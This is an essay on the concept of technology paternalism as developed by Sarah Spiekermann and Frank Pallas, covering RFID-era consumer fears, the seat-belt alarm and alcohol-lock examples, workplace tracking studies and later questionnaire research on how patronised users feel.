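# Technology Paternalism: Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas on Machines That Overrule Their Users

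## Smart objects, paternalism and consumer fears before 2005

Technology paternalism is a term from computing ethics for machines that act automatically on people who cannot overrule them. Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas, two researchers in Berlin, popularized it. In *Technology Paternalism*, a working paper dated 14 October 2005, they argued that debate about computers in everyday objects had focused too narrowly on privacy and data security. They asked how people can keep control of automated surroundings and proposed a general right to the last word. The journal *Poiesis & Praxis* published the paper in 2006.

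In 2005 Spiekermann was an assistant professor of information systems at Humboldt University, and Pallas was working towards a doctorate at the Technical University of Berlin. Spiekermann later became a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business and has worked mainly on ethics in IT system design. Pallas moved from information security in organisations to privacy engineering, the practice of building data-protection rules into software.

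### Ubiquitous computing, RFID and calm technology

Mark Weiser, a researcher at the Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto, popularized the phrase "ubiquitous computing" in 1991. He meant a world in which small networked computers sit inside ordinary objects and people use them largely without noticing. By 2005 the part of this vision closest to reaching shops was radio-frequency identification, or RFID.

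An RFID tag on a milk carton consists of a chip and a thin antenna. The cheap kind that retailers wanted for groceries has no battery. It uses radio energy from a reading device to reply with a number, and nobody has to touch or see the tag. This number, the Electronic Product Code, includes a serial number for that one carton, whereas a barcode identifies the kind of product. The chip stores little else. Spiekermann explains in *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*, a draft book of 2007, that the number is a key to records that manufacturers, hauliers and shops keep on the internet.

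Once many objects carry such tags, other machines can act on them. Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, retells a scenario in which a refrigerator tracks what a family eats, draws up a shopping list, gets quotes from five supermarkets and orders from the cheapest. At the checkout, the whole trolley rolls past a reader and the till registers everything at once, without the shopper pressing any buttons. Weiser and his colleague John Seely Brown called the ideal behind such scenes "calm technology". It stays in the background and needs little attention, but people cannot easily stop a machine they don't notice.

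Engineers had a serious argument for leaving people out of their devices' decisions. David Tennenhouse of Intel Research, as Brey summarises him, held that someone surrounded by hundreds of devices cannot instruct each of them, and that people who insist on doing so become glorified input and output devices for their own machines. On this view, people gain control over what matters by leaving the rest to the devices. Brey grants that this can happen but lists ways it can fail. A refrigerator may wrongly infer what its owner wants. Even when it infers correctly, the owner may have to struggle with it to get something else. Its settings may also reflect a third party's interests as well as the owner's.

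### Why the debate was about privacy

The tags that retailers planned to use would respond to any RFID reader, without encryption, from perhaps six to eight metres away. A stranger could therefore learn what was in someone's bag, or recognise a person again by the tag in their wristwatch. Campaigners took up the issue. In its press release *Customers say*, the German civil-rights group FoeBuD revealed that the retailer Metro Group had hidden RFID chips in the loyalty cards of its model supermarket in Rheinberg. Metro withdrew 10,000 cards. In the United States, news that Benetton would put tags in its clothes led to a boycott campaign.

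Surveillance also dominated the fears about RFID in the German popular press. Spiekermann (2006), in *Adoption of RFID*, found that it accounted for 71% of the fears mentioned between November 2003 and April 2004, most of them about surveillance by companies, while job losses made up 7%. Researchers had similar priorities. In *Disappearing Computers Everywhere*, an early survey of the social effects of smart objects from ETH Zurich, Bohn, Coroamă and colleagues called privacy probably the most prominent concern. They also discussed handing control to machines and asked who would be responsible for what a machine did on its own, so the topic that Spiekermann and Pallas took up had already received some attention in the field.

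The emphasis also reflected what had been built. Spiekermann reviewed the applications that a leading engineering magazine described between 2002 and 2005 and found that around nine in ten automated the collection of information, mostly about people. Many prototypes gathered data, but fewer acted on it, and people naturally worry first about machines that already exist.

Weiser wrote that the problem, "while often couched in terms of privacy, is really one of control". A survey from the spring of 2005 gives this some support. Günther and Spiekermann (2005), in *RFID and the Perception of Control*, showed 129 German consumers a film about shopping with RFID and offered them one of two protections. One group could lock their tags with a password. The other would have an automatic agent that decided which readers to answer, following preferences the customer had set beforehand. About 73% still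 wanted the shop to disable the tags permanently at the checkout, and only 18% would trust the protection. Participants found both schemes fairly easy to use and liked many of the services they would lose by disabling the tags, but they reported feeling helpless and did not expect to be able to control the network.

### The Metro Group focus groups

Metro was the company most exposed to this distrust, and researchers at Humboldt University held focus groups for it on customers' fears. Spiekermann's draft book describes the design most fully. A marketing agency recruited 26 Berliners by telephone, aged 20 to 60 and from mixed occupations, and a professional moderator led them through three two-hour sessions. The discussion began with loyalty cards and moved to awkward cases raised by the moderator, such as a shop using purchase data for purposes the customer had not wanted. The participants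 then watched a film about Metro's shop of the future, discussed it, and saw a critical television documentary on RFID and privacy.

Spiekermann's 2006 lecture gives five fears as the result:

- strangers reading out what one owns;
- tracking of people through their objects;
- discovery of who associates with whom;
- technology paternalism;
- being held responsible for every object one has bought.

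The researchers supplied the fourth label themselves, while participants talked about embarrassment and interference. One wondered whether something would beep if a customer left a yoghurt beside the till, so that everybody knew. Another imagined picking up some caviar, "and then my computer tells me 'no, this is not for you'". The draft book divides the material slightly differently, into six concerns, and describes this one as a fear of being restricted, educated or exposed by objects that react automatically.

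A moderator had put the 26 participants on their guard first, so their comments cannot show how common their fears were, and Spiekermann openly says that the start was biased. But her example of the priming concerned the misuse of data and did not mention groceries that overrule their users, which makes the caviar remark somewhat more telling than the complaints about tracking. Berthold, Günther and Spiekermann (2005), in *RFID*, drew on the Humboldt studies and others from the Auto-ID Center, an industry-backed research network. They concluded that users needed more control over the tags and proposed a private password to provide it.

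Spiekermann and Ziekow (2005), in *RFID*, presented at a conference in May of that year, examined whether anyone could build such machines. They described technology paternalism as a fear of autonomous machine action that the owner of an object cannot overrule. Their examples include a paper bin that sounds an alarm when someone drops in a battery and a cinema entrance that checks visitors for snacks. They worked backwards from the goal to the steps needed to reach it, a method security analysts call an attack tree. The operator would put a reader at the location, read the product number and compare it with a list of forbidden or permitted goods. Looking up each product's properties online would also work but would cost too much in most places. They therefore expected such controls only where a short list was enough and where few readers were needed or readers were already in place, as on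 a supermarket's smart shelves.

The cinema is an odd example, though, because a cinema that keeps out popcorn bought elsewhere is protecting its own sales, which is not paternalistic in the ordinary sense of the word.

### What counts as paternalism

Spiekermann and Pallas drew on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin for the ordinary sense of paternalism. On his account, one person acts paternalistically towards another by interfering with the other's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and for their own good. A leaflet on the dangers of smoking is not paternalistic, because it interferes with nobody. Hiding a patient's cigarettes at the patient's request is not paternalistic either, because the patient has consented, and nor is a guard stopping a thief, because the guard is protecting someone else.

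John Stuart Mill made the classic objection to paternalism in *On Liberty*, where he argued that society may use force on an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for that person's own good alone. Hofmann's *Technological Paternalism* (2003) sets out the distinction usually drawn in medicine between weak and strong paternalism. Weak paternalism steps in when someone's ability to choose is impaired, as when an injured person in shock refuses help. Strong paternalism overrides a competent choice, as when a hospital refuses to discharge a gravely ill patient who understands that going home means death. Many philosophers find only the strong kind troubling, since the weak kind arguably protects a person's autonomy even though it seems to violate it.

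Around the time of the Berlin paper, scholars were debating a milder form of paternalism. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argued in 2003 for what they called libertarian paternalism. A cafeteria has to put its dishes in some order, and the order affects what people take. Since no order is neutral, they reasoned, the manager may as well choose the one that leaves customers better off, provided that every dish stays on offer. Gregory Mitchell, a law professor, replied in 2005 that the phrase is an oxymoron. He argued that planners can often help people reason better instead of steering them, so paternalism is less inevitable than Sunstein and Thaler suppose. Where some influence is unavoidable, he added, a libertarian would pick the arrangement that best protects free choice, which need not be the one that most improves welfare. The debate bears directly on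 smart objects, because they differ in whether their owners can override them. An alarm that the owner can silence with one touch resembles the cafeteria, but Sunstein and Thaler's defence does not cover an alarm that the owner cannot silence.

Lawrence Lessig, also a legal scholar, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates behaviour as law does, but by different means. A person can break a law against copying music, risk the penalty and perhaps persuade a court that the case was an exception. A player that refuses a disc of doubtful copyright removes those options. Bohn and colleagues draw on Lessig for a related point about privacy, that authorities cannot effectively enforce rules that depend on information they cannot easily gather. Cheap tags and readers weaken that protection by making such information easier to gather, so it may become practical to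 enforce even a rule about batteries in the paper bin, which is hardly worth a policeman's time.

### Earlier uses of the phrase

Readers often credit the idea to Spiekermann and Pallas. Nova (2008), for example, wrote in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* that they coined the term. But even the exact words "technology paternalism" appeared a few months earlier, in the conference paper with Ziekow. The German term may be older still. "Technologie-Paternalismus" appears in a table of fears in *RFID Radio Frequency Identification* (2006), a brochure from FIfF, an association of socially concerned computer scientists. That chapter updates a text that Spiekermann and Ziekow published in November 2004, so the term may date from then.

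The idea that technology itself might be paternalistic is older, and Hofmann examined it carefully in 2003, focusing on hospitals. Critics of modern medicine complained that its machines and tests gave patients less say, and studies had found more paternalistic attitudes among specialists in technology-heavy fields such as radiology than among general practitioners. Hofmann distinguished four complaints and tested each against a version of Dworkin's definition of paternalism that requires an intention to help, an act contrary to the person's current wishes and a limit on autonomy.

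The first complaint is that medical knowledge has become too complex for patients to follow, so experts must decide for them. This meets all the conditions for paternalism and amounts to the ordinary weak kind, although many would answer that technology has widened patients' choices. The second is that test results take precedence over what the patient feels and reports. Hofmann thinks the definition can be stretched to cover this, but that it is neither weak nor strong paternalism, because nobody claims that the patient's judgement is impaired or sets out to override it. The third is that screening finds conditions in people who felt well and had not sought help. A doctor who orders a predictive test out of concern for a patient may fail to foresee that a positive result will make the patient's health insurance extremely expensive.

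Hofmann had the most trouble with the last complaint, that health services apply technology too early and too often and so create "pseudodisease", conditions that would never have bothered anyone. Patients lose autonomy here too, but no one intends to limit it for their benefit, so this does not fit the definition of paternalism. Hofmann preferred to revise the concept rather than reject the word, arguing that social structures and habits of thought can restrict a person as effectively as another person's deliberate act, and that responsibility must then lie partly with the whole system.

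Hofmann's technological paternalism therefore differs from Spiekermann and Pallas's. In his cases, doctors and health services still act, and no device makes a decision by itself that people cannot override. Both concepts share a difficulty, because paternalism implies an intention to help, and neither a paper bin nor an overused scanner has one. J. M. Williams also used "Technological Paternalism" as a title, in the magazine *Prism* in December 2004. Spiekermann and Pallas cite Williams but not Hofmann.

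## The paper of 2005 and 2006: definition, examples and remedy

Spiekermann and Pallas published their argument three times. The working paper of October 2005 had the subtitle *Wider Implications of RFID and Sensor Networks*, which they changed to *Wider Implications of Ubiquitous Computing* for the 2006 journal version. An extended German version, whose subtitle translates as "social effects of ubiquitous computing beyond privacy", came out in 2007 in a book edited by Friedemann Mattern of ETH Zurich. The broader subtitles suited the paper better, since the working paper had already dealt with ubiquitous computing in general from the first line of its abstract.

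Spiekermann and Pallas warned that people "may be subdued to machines' autonomous actions", evidently meaning subjected to them. Their case rests on reasoning about what the technology could do, and it had little empirical support at this stage. Spiekermann mentions that two thesis students, Hannah Krasnova and Ewa Baran, confirmed the phenomenon with a group of international students at Humboldt University, but a seminar paper about one group of students is weak evidence.

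That reasoning starts from sensing, since a paper bin can respond to a battery only if it has a sensor. Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007), in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, summarise the next step, which is that machines able to sense what is rightful and what is not will limit what people do, and may end up enforcing complete compliance. Spiekermann and Pallas expected "the objects people use or are surrounded with" to form a new kind of "potentially paternalistic interface".

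Sensing does not necessarily lead to limiting, though. The German version cites a 2004 CNN report on a car that can read road signs. Such a car might show the speed limit on the dashboard, sound a warning when the driver exceeds it, or prevent the driver from exceeding it. All three designs could use the same camera and sign-reading software, but only the last takes the decision away from the driver.

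### The definition

In the paper, Spiekermann and Pallas briefly define technology paternalism as "uncontrolled autonomous action of machines that cannot be overruled by object owners", a definition that Kinder and colleagues quote. In a passage that Nova quotes, they explain that this extends the general notion of paternalism because machines act by themselves and because their coded rules can turn them into "absolute" forces that people may no longer be able to overrule.

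"Autonomous" can simply mean that the machine acts without a command at that moment, as a thermostat does. The idea of an absolute rule is more interesting. A nurse who has hidden a patient's cigarettes may relent if the patient pleads, but a coded rule allows no appeal unless its programmer provided for one. It also treats everyone who meets its conditions alike, including people whose circumstances the programmer never considered.

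The two statements differ slightly. In the longer passage machines *can* become absolute, while in the short definition they already are, because nobody can overrule them. The short definition therefore excludes a machine that acts by itself but lets its owner overrule it.

The words "object owners" cause another difficulty. They suit RFID, where a shop's reader acts on a carton of milk that belongs to the customer, but they fit less well when the person affected owns neither the machine nor the thing it acts on. If an employer can switch off a safety device on a company drill but the worker holding the drill cannot, the definition, read literally, would miss the case because the owner still has the last word. Spiekermann and Pallas probably did not intend this, since they wrote more generally in the abstract about how "people" can keep control.

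### The seat-belt alarm

One of their examples is a car that beeps when its driver has not fastened the seat belt. According to Nova, Spiekermann and Pallas show that such situations meet the general criteria for paternalism. Some of the criteria are easy to check. The car sounds the alarm by itself. The driver has not agreed to it, except by buying the car, which means little if every car on sale beeps. A belt mainly protects the person wearing it, so the alarm is plausibly for the driver's own good.

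It is harder to say whether the alarm interferes with the driver's liberty. A single chime only informs, like the leaflet about smoking. An alarm that continues after the driver has understood the message is meant to make driving without a belt unpleasant. The driver can still do it by putting up with the noise. It seems fair to count this as interference, though mild.

Whether the driver can overrule the alarm depends on what counts as the machine's action. If the action is the noise, a driver without an off switch can end it only by obeying, so the alarm meets the definition. If the action is the attempt to get the belt fastened, the driver overrules it by driving on. The first reading is more literal, since the machine only beeps. But an alarm that people can ignore is hardly an absolute force, so the example fits the wording of the definition better than the worry behind it.

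An older device fits both. In a separate essay on technology that steers behaviour, Brey (2006) describes American cars of the mid-1970s that would not start until the people in them had buckled up. Federal law briefly required this. Weight sensors detected which seats were occupied, and an electric link disabled the starter while the belt for any occupied seat was unfastened. A buzzer also sounded. Drivers could avoid complying only with a trick, such as fastening the belt first and then sitting on it.

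Brey calls such devices "behavior-steering technology". One of their main functions is to make users behave as another party in control of the technology wants, whether or not the users want it too. The term applies even if that party does not mean well.

It is less clear whether technology paternalism must be for the person's own good. The definition as quoted has no such condition, so Spiekermann and Ziekow's cinema entrance would qualify, although it protects the cinema's sales. But Spiekermann and Pallas presented their concept as an extension of paternalism, and an extension would normally keep the original conditions, including this one. They also tested the seat-belt alarm against those conditions, which would have been unnecessary if an action that nobody can overrule were enough. The concept therefore seems to include the welfare condition, and authors writing in 2024 made it explicit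 by adding a claim about the user's welfare to the definition.

### Why calm and control conflict

Spiekermann and Pallas wrote that "if machines are controlled, then they are not calm any more." People have to notice a machine and give it some attention to control it, but engineers of ubiquitous computing want their systems to be invisible and to adapt seamlessly. Spiekermann and Pallas asked whether this conflict could ever be resolved.

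In her 2007 draft book, Spiekermann borrows the psychologist James Averill's distinction between three kinds of control. Cognitive control is being able to understand a threatening event, behavioural control is being able to act on it, and decisional control is having options to choose from. An off switch provides behavioural control, but calm technology undermines cognitive control, and people do not use the switch if they do not know that the machine has decided anything.

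A telephone system called iCAMS used information about a person's situation to work out where best to reach them, and redirected calls between mobile phones and shared phones in homes and offices. In tests, some callers were puzzled when a colleague of the person they wanted picked up, and callers tended to feel slightly uneasy because they did not know where a call would go. The engineers had to remove some of the automation. The unease arose because the system acted without demanding the callers' attention, as calm technology is supposed to, but this was not paternalism, since the system was not overriding anyone for their own good.

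Even trained pilots have this trouble, and commonly ask what the automation in their cockpit is doing and why. Spiekermann cites a review from the automation literature, which found that 88% of commercial aviation accidents involving human error also involved a problem with situation awareness, roughly the crew's grasp of what was going on. Nobody watches a refrigerator as carefully as pilots watch their instruments, which they are paid to do.

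The conflict is only partial, because people need to pay attention only when they disagree with the machine. A lamp with a motion sensor and an ordinary wall switch, for instance, rarely needs attention. The main difficulty is with decisions that leave no trace, as would happen if a refrigerator dropped butter from the weekly order without notifying anyone. Designers of software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, have partly addressed this by advising that an agent should give reasons for its suggestions, be quick to pause and resume, and take over decisions only gradually. Experiments on interruptions likewise found that people worked better when they could choose when to deal with a message. But such measures take the user's time, and with hundreds of devices, the situation Tennenhouse had in mind, even considerate explanations would add up to a lot of distraction. Some of the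 conflict therefore remains, and designers have to choose which decisions are worth interrupting someone for.

### The patrons behind the machine

Spiekermann and Pallas wrote that "this power does not lie in the hands of technology itself," because technology only follows the rules that people have put into it. Their talk of autonomous machines and absolute forces describes how a machine behaves once it is in place, after somebody has decided what it will treat as right and wrong. They asked who would make that decision if technology paternalism became a reality, and named three groups of potential patrons: the engineers of ubiquitous computing, its marketers, and the regulators who influence how applications are designed.

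The patron behind the American starter lock is easy to identify because a federal law required the device. Usually the patron is harder to identify. Spiekermann's draft book quotes automation researcher David Woods's observation that a complex device with a lot of autonomy and weak feedback can look like a living agent with a will of its own. A driver may then wrongly blame the car. Spiekermann and Pallas insist that the rules come from people, which directs the complaint to someone who could change them.

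But their list does not clearly include whoever installs and runs the machine. A cinema, supermarket or employer that checks what people carry may not have engineered or marketed the technology. Kinder and colleagues note that patrons often want to reduce their own liability for accidents, and they propose users as a fourth group, since people also adapt a system to their own purposes.

Any condition about welfare is harder to apply when a device has several patrons. A regulator may require a safety device to protect workers, an engineer may build it because the specification requires it, and an employer may buy it to avoid being sued. The device does the same thing to the worker in every case. If paternalism depends on motive, one has to decide whose motive counts, and the three groups on the authors' list could easily have different ones.

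### The right to the last word

Spiekermann and Pallas's main remedy is that "there should be a general possibility to overrule 'decisions' made by technology". They put "decisions" in quotation marks, in keeping with their view that people make the rules. In the abstract they call this possibility a general "right for the last word" and offer it as one approach to a reasonable balance of interests. They also want a wide public discussion of ubiquitous computing that involves the people affected more deeply. The word "right" suggests a legal claim, but the sentence about overruling reads more like a requirement for designers.

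A household could automate a great deal without violating this right. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer whose work on automation Spiekermann and Pallas cite, described eight to ten ways of dividing control between a person and a computer, from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. In between are machines that suggest an action, ask for approval, or go ahead unless someone stops them, and all of these leave the last word with a person. The right excludes only arrangements in which the machine acts and nobody affected can stop or reverse what it does.

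Spiekermann and Pallas allowed for exceptions, cases in which people may not overrule the machine, but wanted people to consider them "very carefully". Nova thought this recommendation fundamental, but used "exception" to mean an unusual event that breaks the patterns a machine has learned. Nova imagined a system that calls the emergency services because a grandmother has not opened her refrigerator for two weeks, when she has gone to visit her grandson. In Nova's experience, engineers often play such cases down.

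The grandmother's case is a good argument for giving users the last word, because no rule written in advance will cover every change of plan. But that right would be hard for her to use in practice. She is not at home when the machine acts, so a button on the refrigerator would not help her. She would need to hear about the call before it went out, which brings back the problem of attention.

In the preface to the 2007 draft, Spiekermann wrote that she had not been interested in normative judgements about how ubiquitous computing should develop. She wanted to know how consumer markets would react and how engineers should design the technology so that it would sell. But a general right to overrule machines is a normative judgement. If customers turned out not to mind machines without an override, the commercial reason for providing one would disappear, but the argument from paternalism would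 still stand, at least for those who did mind.

### Drilling without glasses and driving drunk

According to Kinder and colleagues, Spiekermann and Pallas also held that technology that controls people should limit an action only when the action causes costs to someone other than the person or institution that takes it. They considered any other use paternalistic and thought designers should avoid it. This rule closely resembles Mill's harm principle, with machines in the place of society and "costs" in the place of "harm". It also suggests where exceptions to the right to the last word might be legitimate.

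The authors illustrate the rule with someone who drills without safety glasses and gets hurt: "that is their choice and they have to bear the consequences". By this reasoning, a machine should not prevent people from drilling without glasses. The example is persuasive as long as the person drilling bears the consequences, but someone who loses an eye also costs a health insurer money, and perhaps an employer and a family. If these costs count, the rule permits the restriction that the authors reject. To keep their example, they would have to exclude indirect costs and count only something closer to direct harm. Even then, the workplace is a difficult case, because an employer who lets workers take the risk may have to compensate them.

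The sources for the German version include Saab's announcement of an alcohol lock, a device intended to discourage drunk driving by locking the driver out. A drunk driver endangers passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, so the rule permits the lock even though it also protects the driver. Even this seemingly easy case requires a broad reading of the rule. Most drunk journeys end without a crash and so harm nobody else, but the lock has to act before anyone knows how the journey will end. The rule must therefore cover the risk of harm. It then also covers speeding, so a rule meant to restrain machines would permit many of them on the road, including a car that reads road signs and prevents the driver from exceeding the limit.

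The rule and the definition also give different results for the alcohol lock. The lock acts by itself and the driver cannot overrule it, so it is technology paternalism under the definition as quoted. Under the rule it is not paternalistic, because drunk driving endangers others. The contradiction disappears if the definition tacitly requires the machine to act for the person's own good, which is another reason to read it that way.

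Even if the lock passes the test, the question of how it should work remains. A faulty sensor might strand a sober driver, and someone who has been drinking might need the car to escape a wildfire. An emergency override would help both of them, but any drunk driver could use it too. One compromise would be a lock that drivers can override but that records each override. The driver would have to justify the decision afterwards and could plead an exception, as people who break a law can. Lessig feared that software would remove this chance. However, some drunk drivers would get onto the road, and a society might reasonably find that unacceptable.

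Kinder and colleagues object that the rule only shifts the question to who decides what is good for the general public. The objection is fair, though it also applies to Mill's principle and to most laws. It is more pressing for machines because someone has to settle the answer before the device leaves the factory. A court can hear what happened before judging whether an action harmed others, but engineers and regulators have to choose an alcohol lock's threshold in advance, without knowing the drivers.

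## 2007 to 2024: studies among road workers and consumers

Spiekermann's 2007 draft book describes a series of experiments on consumers and control, which Metro sponsored between 2004 and 2006. The series included the survey on protecting RFID tags and involved more than 500 people. Across the series, more than 60% wanted the shop to destroy the tags at the exit.

Other tests in the book come closer to technology paternalism, because they concern machines that act as well as collect data. Spiekermann asked about 4,000 people whether they would use or buy services such as an intelligent refrigerator, a speed-control system for cars and an automatic garage service. Their answers depended strongly on how they felt about each service, which in turn depended on how much control they expected to have. Privacy mattered much less than some researchers had assumed. This supports her and Pallas's complaint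 that the debate was too narrow. However, the participants judged only descriptions, and Spiekermann called the scenarios only "vaguely probable". People who have never lived with a refrigerator that overrules them may not know how much it would bother them.

### Potholes and gritting lorries

Kinder and colleagues spent two years studying a large British road maintenance company, interviewing managers, foremen and crews, sitting in on meetings about new technology and riding along in vans. The company wanted as much data as it could get. It shared its work with other contractors and subcontractors, so it often had to prove who had done what. The work was also dangerous, and a good safety record helped to win contracts.

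Safety rules already governed the workers' day. A worker without a high-visibility jacket could expect a reprimand, and some complained of a "nanny culture". But workers could also use the rules to argue against doing unsafe jobs. Kinder watched a two-man crew decline to repair the largest potholes on a road because they lacked the machine or the extra men to do it safely. The crew then filled some holes in the middle of the road anyway, one man shovelling while the other looked out for cars.

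The inspectors recorded potholes on handheld computers, and managers planned to add a "GPS button" that an inspector would press while standing beside a hole to store its position. Managers expected repair crews to find holes faster and so spend less time in traffic. One inspector, K., disliked the idea at once. Where stopping was dangerous, such as on a three-lane roundabout, he would memorise a defect as he drove past and write it down once he had parked. In bad weather he could hardly read the screen outdoors, so he preferred to enter his data in a café. The new system would rule out both habits. K. also knew the roads well and saw the button as one more attempt to control his work.

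K.'s manager suggested that inspectors could stand on the kerb if the road was unsafe. This was possible because the system was accurate only to within ten metres, but that imprecision also meant a repair crew often could not use it to work out which of several holes to fill. Both sides cited safety, and K. seems to have had the better argument about the roundabout.

The company had already fitted GPS trackers to gritting lorries in one area, to trace stolen vehicles and show clients what work it had done. The manager in charge reassured the drivers that nobody would sit watching the data all day. The data later showed some drivers speeding, and the company used it to discipline them. The drivers doubted the data because they had seen the system show lorries in the wrong place during trials, but they accepted it after the manager explained how the system calculated speed. Later a driver had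 an accident, and the tracker data confirmed that he had not exceeded the limit. After that, many of his colleagues viewed the system more favourably.

An employee in a control room that followed emergency support vehicles by camera and GPS said that drivers now agreed that tracking "protects the guys as well". But the crew of the one vehicle with a camera on board told Kinder that they disliked it and were convinced its purpose was to watch them. Kinder and colleagues add that the company, not the drivers, was liable for any damage, which weakens the claim that tracking protected them.

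### Three objections and what a defender can answer

Kinder and colleagues drew three objections to the concept of technology paternalism from these cases. The workplace was already paternalistic before the devices arrived, which is why managers bought them. Workers also use both rules and devices for their own ends, so the devices control them less than managers hope. And the law makes employers pay for accidents, so an employer who leaves workers to take their own risks may end up in court.

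A defender of the 2005 paper could reply that none of these systems is a clear case of technology paternalism. A tracker recorded a lorry's speed, but a manager read the record and decided to punish the driver, who could argue with the manager. Kinder and colleagues partly concede this when they remark that Spiekermann and Pallas assume a fully automatic system that did not yet exist. The GPS button comes closest, because it would have rejected any position entered later from the van, and an inspector could not have overruled it.

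The devices may have changed things even though the paternalism was older than they were. Before the trackers caught anyone, the drivers' manager had been easy-going and supported drivers who needed to make an unplanned trip. Speeding presumably went unnoticed. Speed limits protect other people, so the paper's harm-to-others rule allows using trackers to enforce them, but the same tracking record also shows a private errand. Kinder and colleagues themselves concede that paternalism supported by such technology "may well be of a different quality".

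There is good but limited evidence that workers adapt systems to their own ends. Workers testing a device that measured their exposure to vibration rejected a version worn on the wrist and got one like a mobile phone. Kinder and colleagues expected the GPS button to change little, partly because it was inaccurate and the inspectors resisted it. But this was a prediction, since the button was not yet in use, and more accurate positioning would give the inspectors less leeway. A workaround is also a poor substitute for a right to the last word, since the person who uses it may be punished. The data happened to clear the driver, but he had no say in whether the company collected it.

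The objection about liability is the hardest to answer. A worker who drills without safety glasses may cost the employer contracts as well as compensation, so the harm-to-others rule no longer clearly protects that choice. A defender could say that liability explains why an employer wants a safeguard, but not why the worker must be unable to override it. As with the alcohol lock, one compromise would be an override that leaves a record, but a court could reasonably find that an employer who supplied it had not done enough. The drilling example therefore works much better for people using their own tools at home.

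### Wong on unavoidable paternalism

In *Technology, Recommendation and Design*, the philosopher Wong (2011) argued that technology inevitably interferes with its users. Wong was trying to persuade other philosophers to advise the public on living with technology, which many hesitated to do because telling people how to live seemed paternalistic.

Wong begins with the ideal that people should be free to follow their own view of a good life where they harm nobody else. He takes the many such views to be equally valid. But technology is not neutral, because its design makes some ways of living easier than others. A small number of specialists choose the design, and most users have no part in it, so some users' devices will favour values they do not share. Wong concludes that the ideal cannot be achieved as long as these users go on using technology.

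He cautions that the argument is not a defence of paternalism and may not even concern paternalism "in the strict sense", since designers may be serving their own economic interests. He adds that it depends on the assumption that people cannot give up technology or easily switch to a product that suits them better.

Wong does not discuss Spiekermann and Pallas, and his argument does not refute their main demand, that users be able to overrule their machines. He shows at most that every device influences its users, but a device can influence people and still let them overrule it. A seat-belt alarm with an off switch encourages drivers to wear the belt but leaves the decision to them, as Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria leaves the choice of food to its customers.

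The argument undermines the hope that an override would make a machine neutral, because somebody has to decide which actions the user can cancel and whether the button is easy to find. Wong wants philosophers to work out with the public which values people already hold and to bring these to the designers, which resembles Spiekermann and Pallas's call for wide public discussion. But he is less willing to give users the last word. He also wants philosophers to defend a design's intended use and to criticise people who depart from it, although he accepts that some departures, which might include K.'s habit of inspecting roundabouts from a moving van, are improvements that designers should adopt.

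### Measuring how patronised people feel

Marketing researchers revived the topic in the 2020s to find out why people refuse devices that would be useful to them. Rochi's *Essays on Technology Paternalism* (2024), a dissertation from the University of Bamberg, opens with a review, first published in 2023, of 110 publications. Rochi argued that beyond some point help feels like being parented, whereas in the usual models of technology acceptance more help makes a product more useful and therefore more welcome. He relied on reactance theory, according to which people try to regain a freedom they feel is under threat.

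In the review, Rochi divided technology paternalism into four parts: the device acts autonomously, the user feels less free, the user cannot overrule the device without losing some of its functions, and someone claims that the action is mainly for the user's good. He compared them to factors in a multiplication, where one zero makes the product zero.

Rochi, Rauschnabel and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Technology paternalism*, turned this into a questionnaire. They treated the product's autonomy as a precondition, since smart products act autonomously by definition, and kept the other three parts. They required the claim about welfare because without it, a device that restricts its users merely reduces their autonomy. This requirement settles a point that Spiekermann and Pallas had left unclear, and it would exclude the cinema that scans its visitors for snacks.

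In another respect the new definition is much looser than the old one. One interviewee felt disregarded when a device made a backup without asking him. He could have turned the backups off but would have risked losing data, so Rochi and colleagues count the case as paternalism. The 2005 definition excludes any machine that its owner can switch off. The newer studies therefore cover many everyday irritations as well as machines that nobody can overrule.

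To build the questionnaire, the researchers interviewed 15 users of smart devices and collected statements from the transcripts. Adding items from earlier publications gave them 89 candidates, which experts and consumers cut to 28. Then 280 people from a German online panel each rated one device, chosen at random from those they knew something about. The list included smart watches, coffee machines, autocorrect and autonomous cars. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, left 16 items in three groups, and a new sample of 323 people confirmed the grouping. Seven items concern limits on freedom, five concern the inability to overrule the device, and four concern the intention to promote the user's welfare. In the sample of 280, the average score for each group of items was between 2.8 and 3.4 on a seven-point scale, so most respondents did not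 feel strongly patronised.

The welfare items are the weakest part of the questionnaire. One reads, "The technology wants the best for me, even if that means overruling me." But two of the four cover only whether the technology makes the user follow rules or regulations, not whom the rules benefit. A driver could agree with both about an alcohol lock that exists to protect pedestrians. The questionnaire thus blurs the distinction the welfare condition was meant to draw between overruling users for their own good and overruling them for the good of others.

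Rochi and colleagues also compared the scores with other ratings of the same devices. A correlation of 1 means two ratings rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Rating of the device | Limiting freedom | Lack of overruling | Welfare intention | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product autonomy | 0.403 | 0.387 | 0.464 | 0.505 |
| Intrusiveness | 0.703 | 0.483 | 0.115 | 0.537 |
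| Perceived usefulness | −0.234 | −0.151 | 0.175 | −0.094 |
| Expected performance (second sample) | −0.329 | −0.062 | 0.149 | −0.118 |

People who thought a device acted more independently also tended to find it more paternalistic. Respondents who felt restricted by a device found it somewhat less useful, while those who thought it meant well found it somewhat more useful. These tendencies largely cancel out, so the overall correlation between paternalism and usefulness, −0.094, is not statistically significant. A similar measure in the second sample gave a weak but significant negative result. Rochi and colleagues had predicted that paternalism would go with lower usefulness, and the overall scores only slightly support this prediction. The separate scores suggest that people object to the restriction far more than to the concern for their welfare.

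Correlations cannot show which rating influences the other. Owners may come to find a device useless because it overrules them, or they may be quicker to call it authoritarian because they already find it useless. Because different people rated different devices, some of the pattern may also reflect differences between products such as coffee machines and cars.

### Vacuum cleaners called JESSI

The dissertation then examines whether feeling patronised puts people off. Schein and Rauschnabel had earlier studied smart glasses for warehouse workers and, using a short improvised scale, linked perceived paternalism to lower acceptance and more resistance. Rochi used the new scale in three larger surveys of German consumers.

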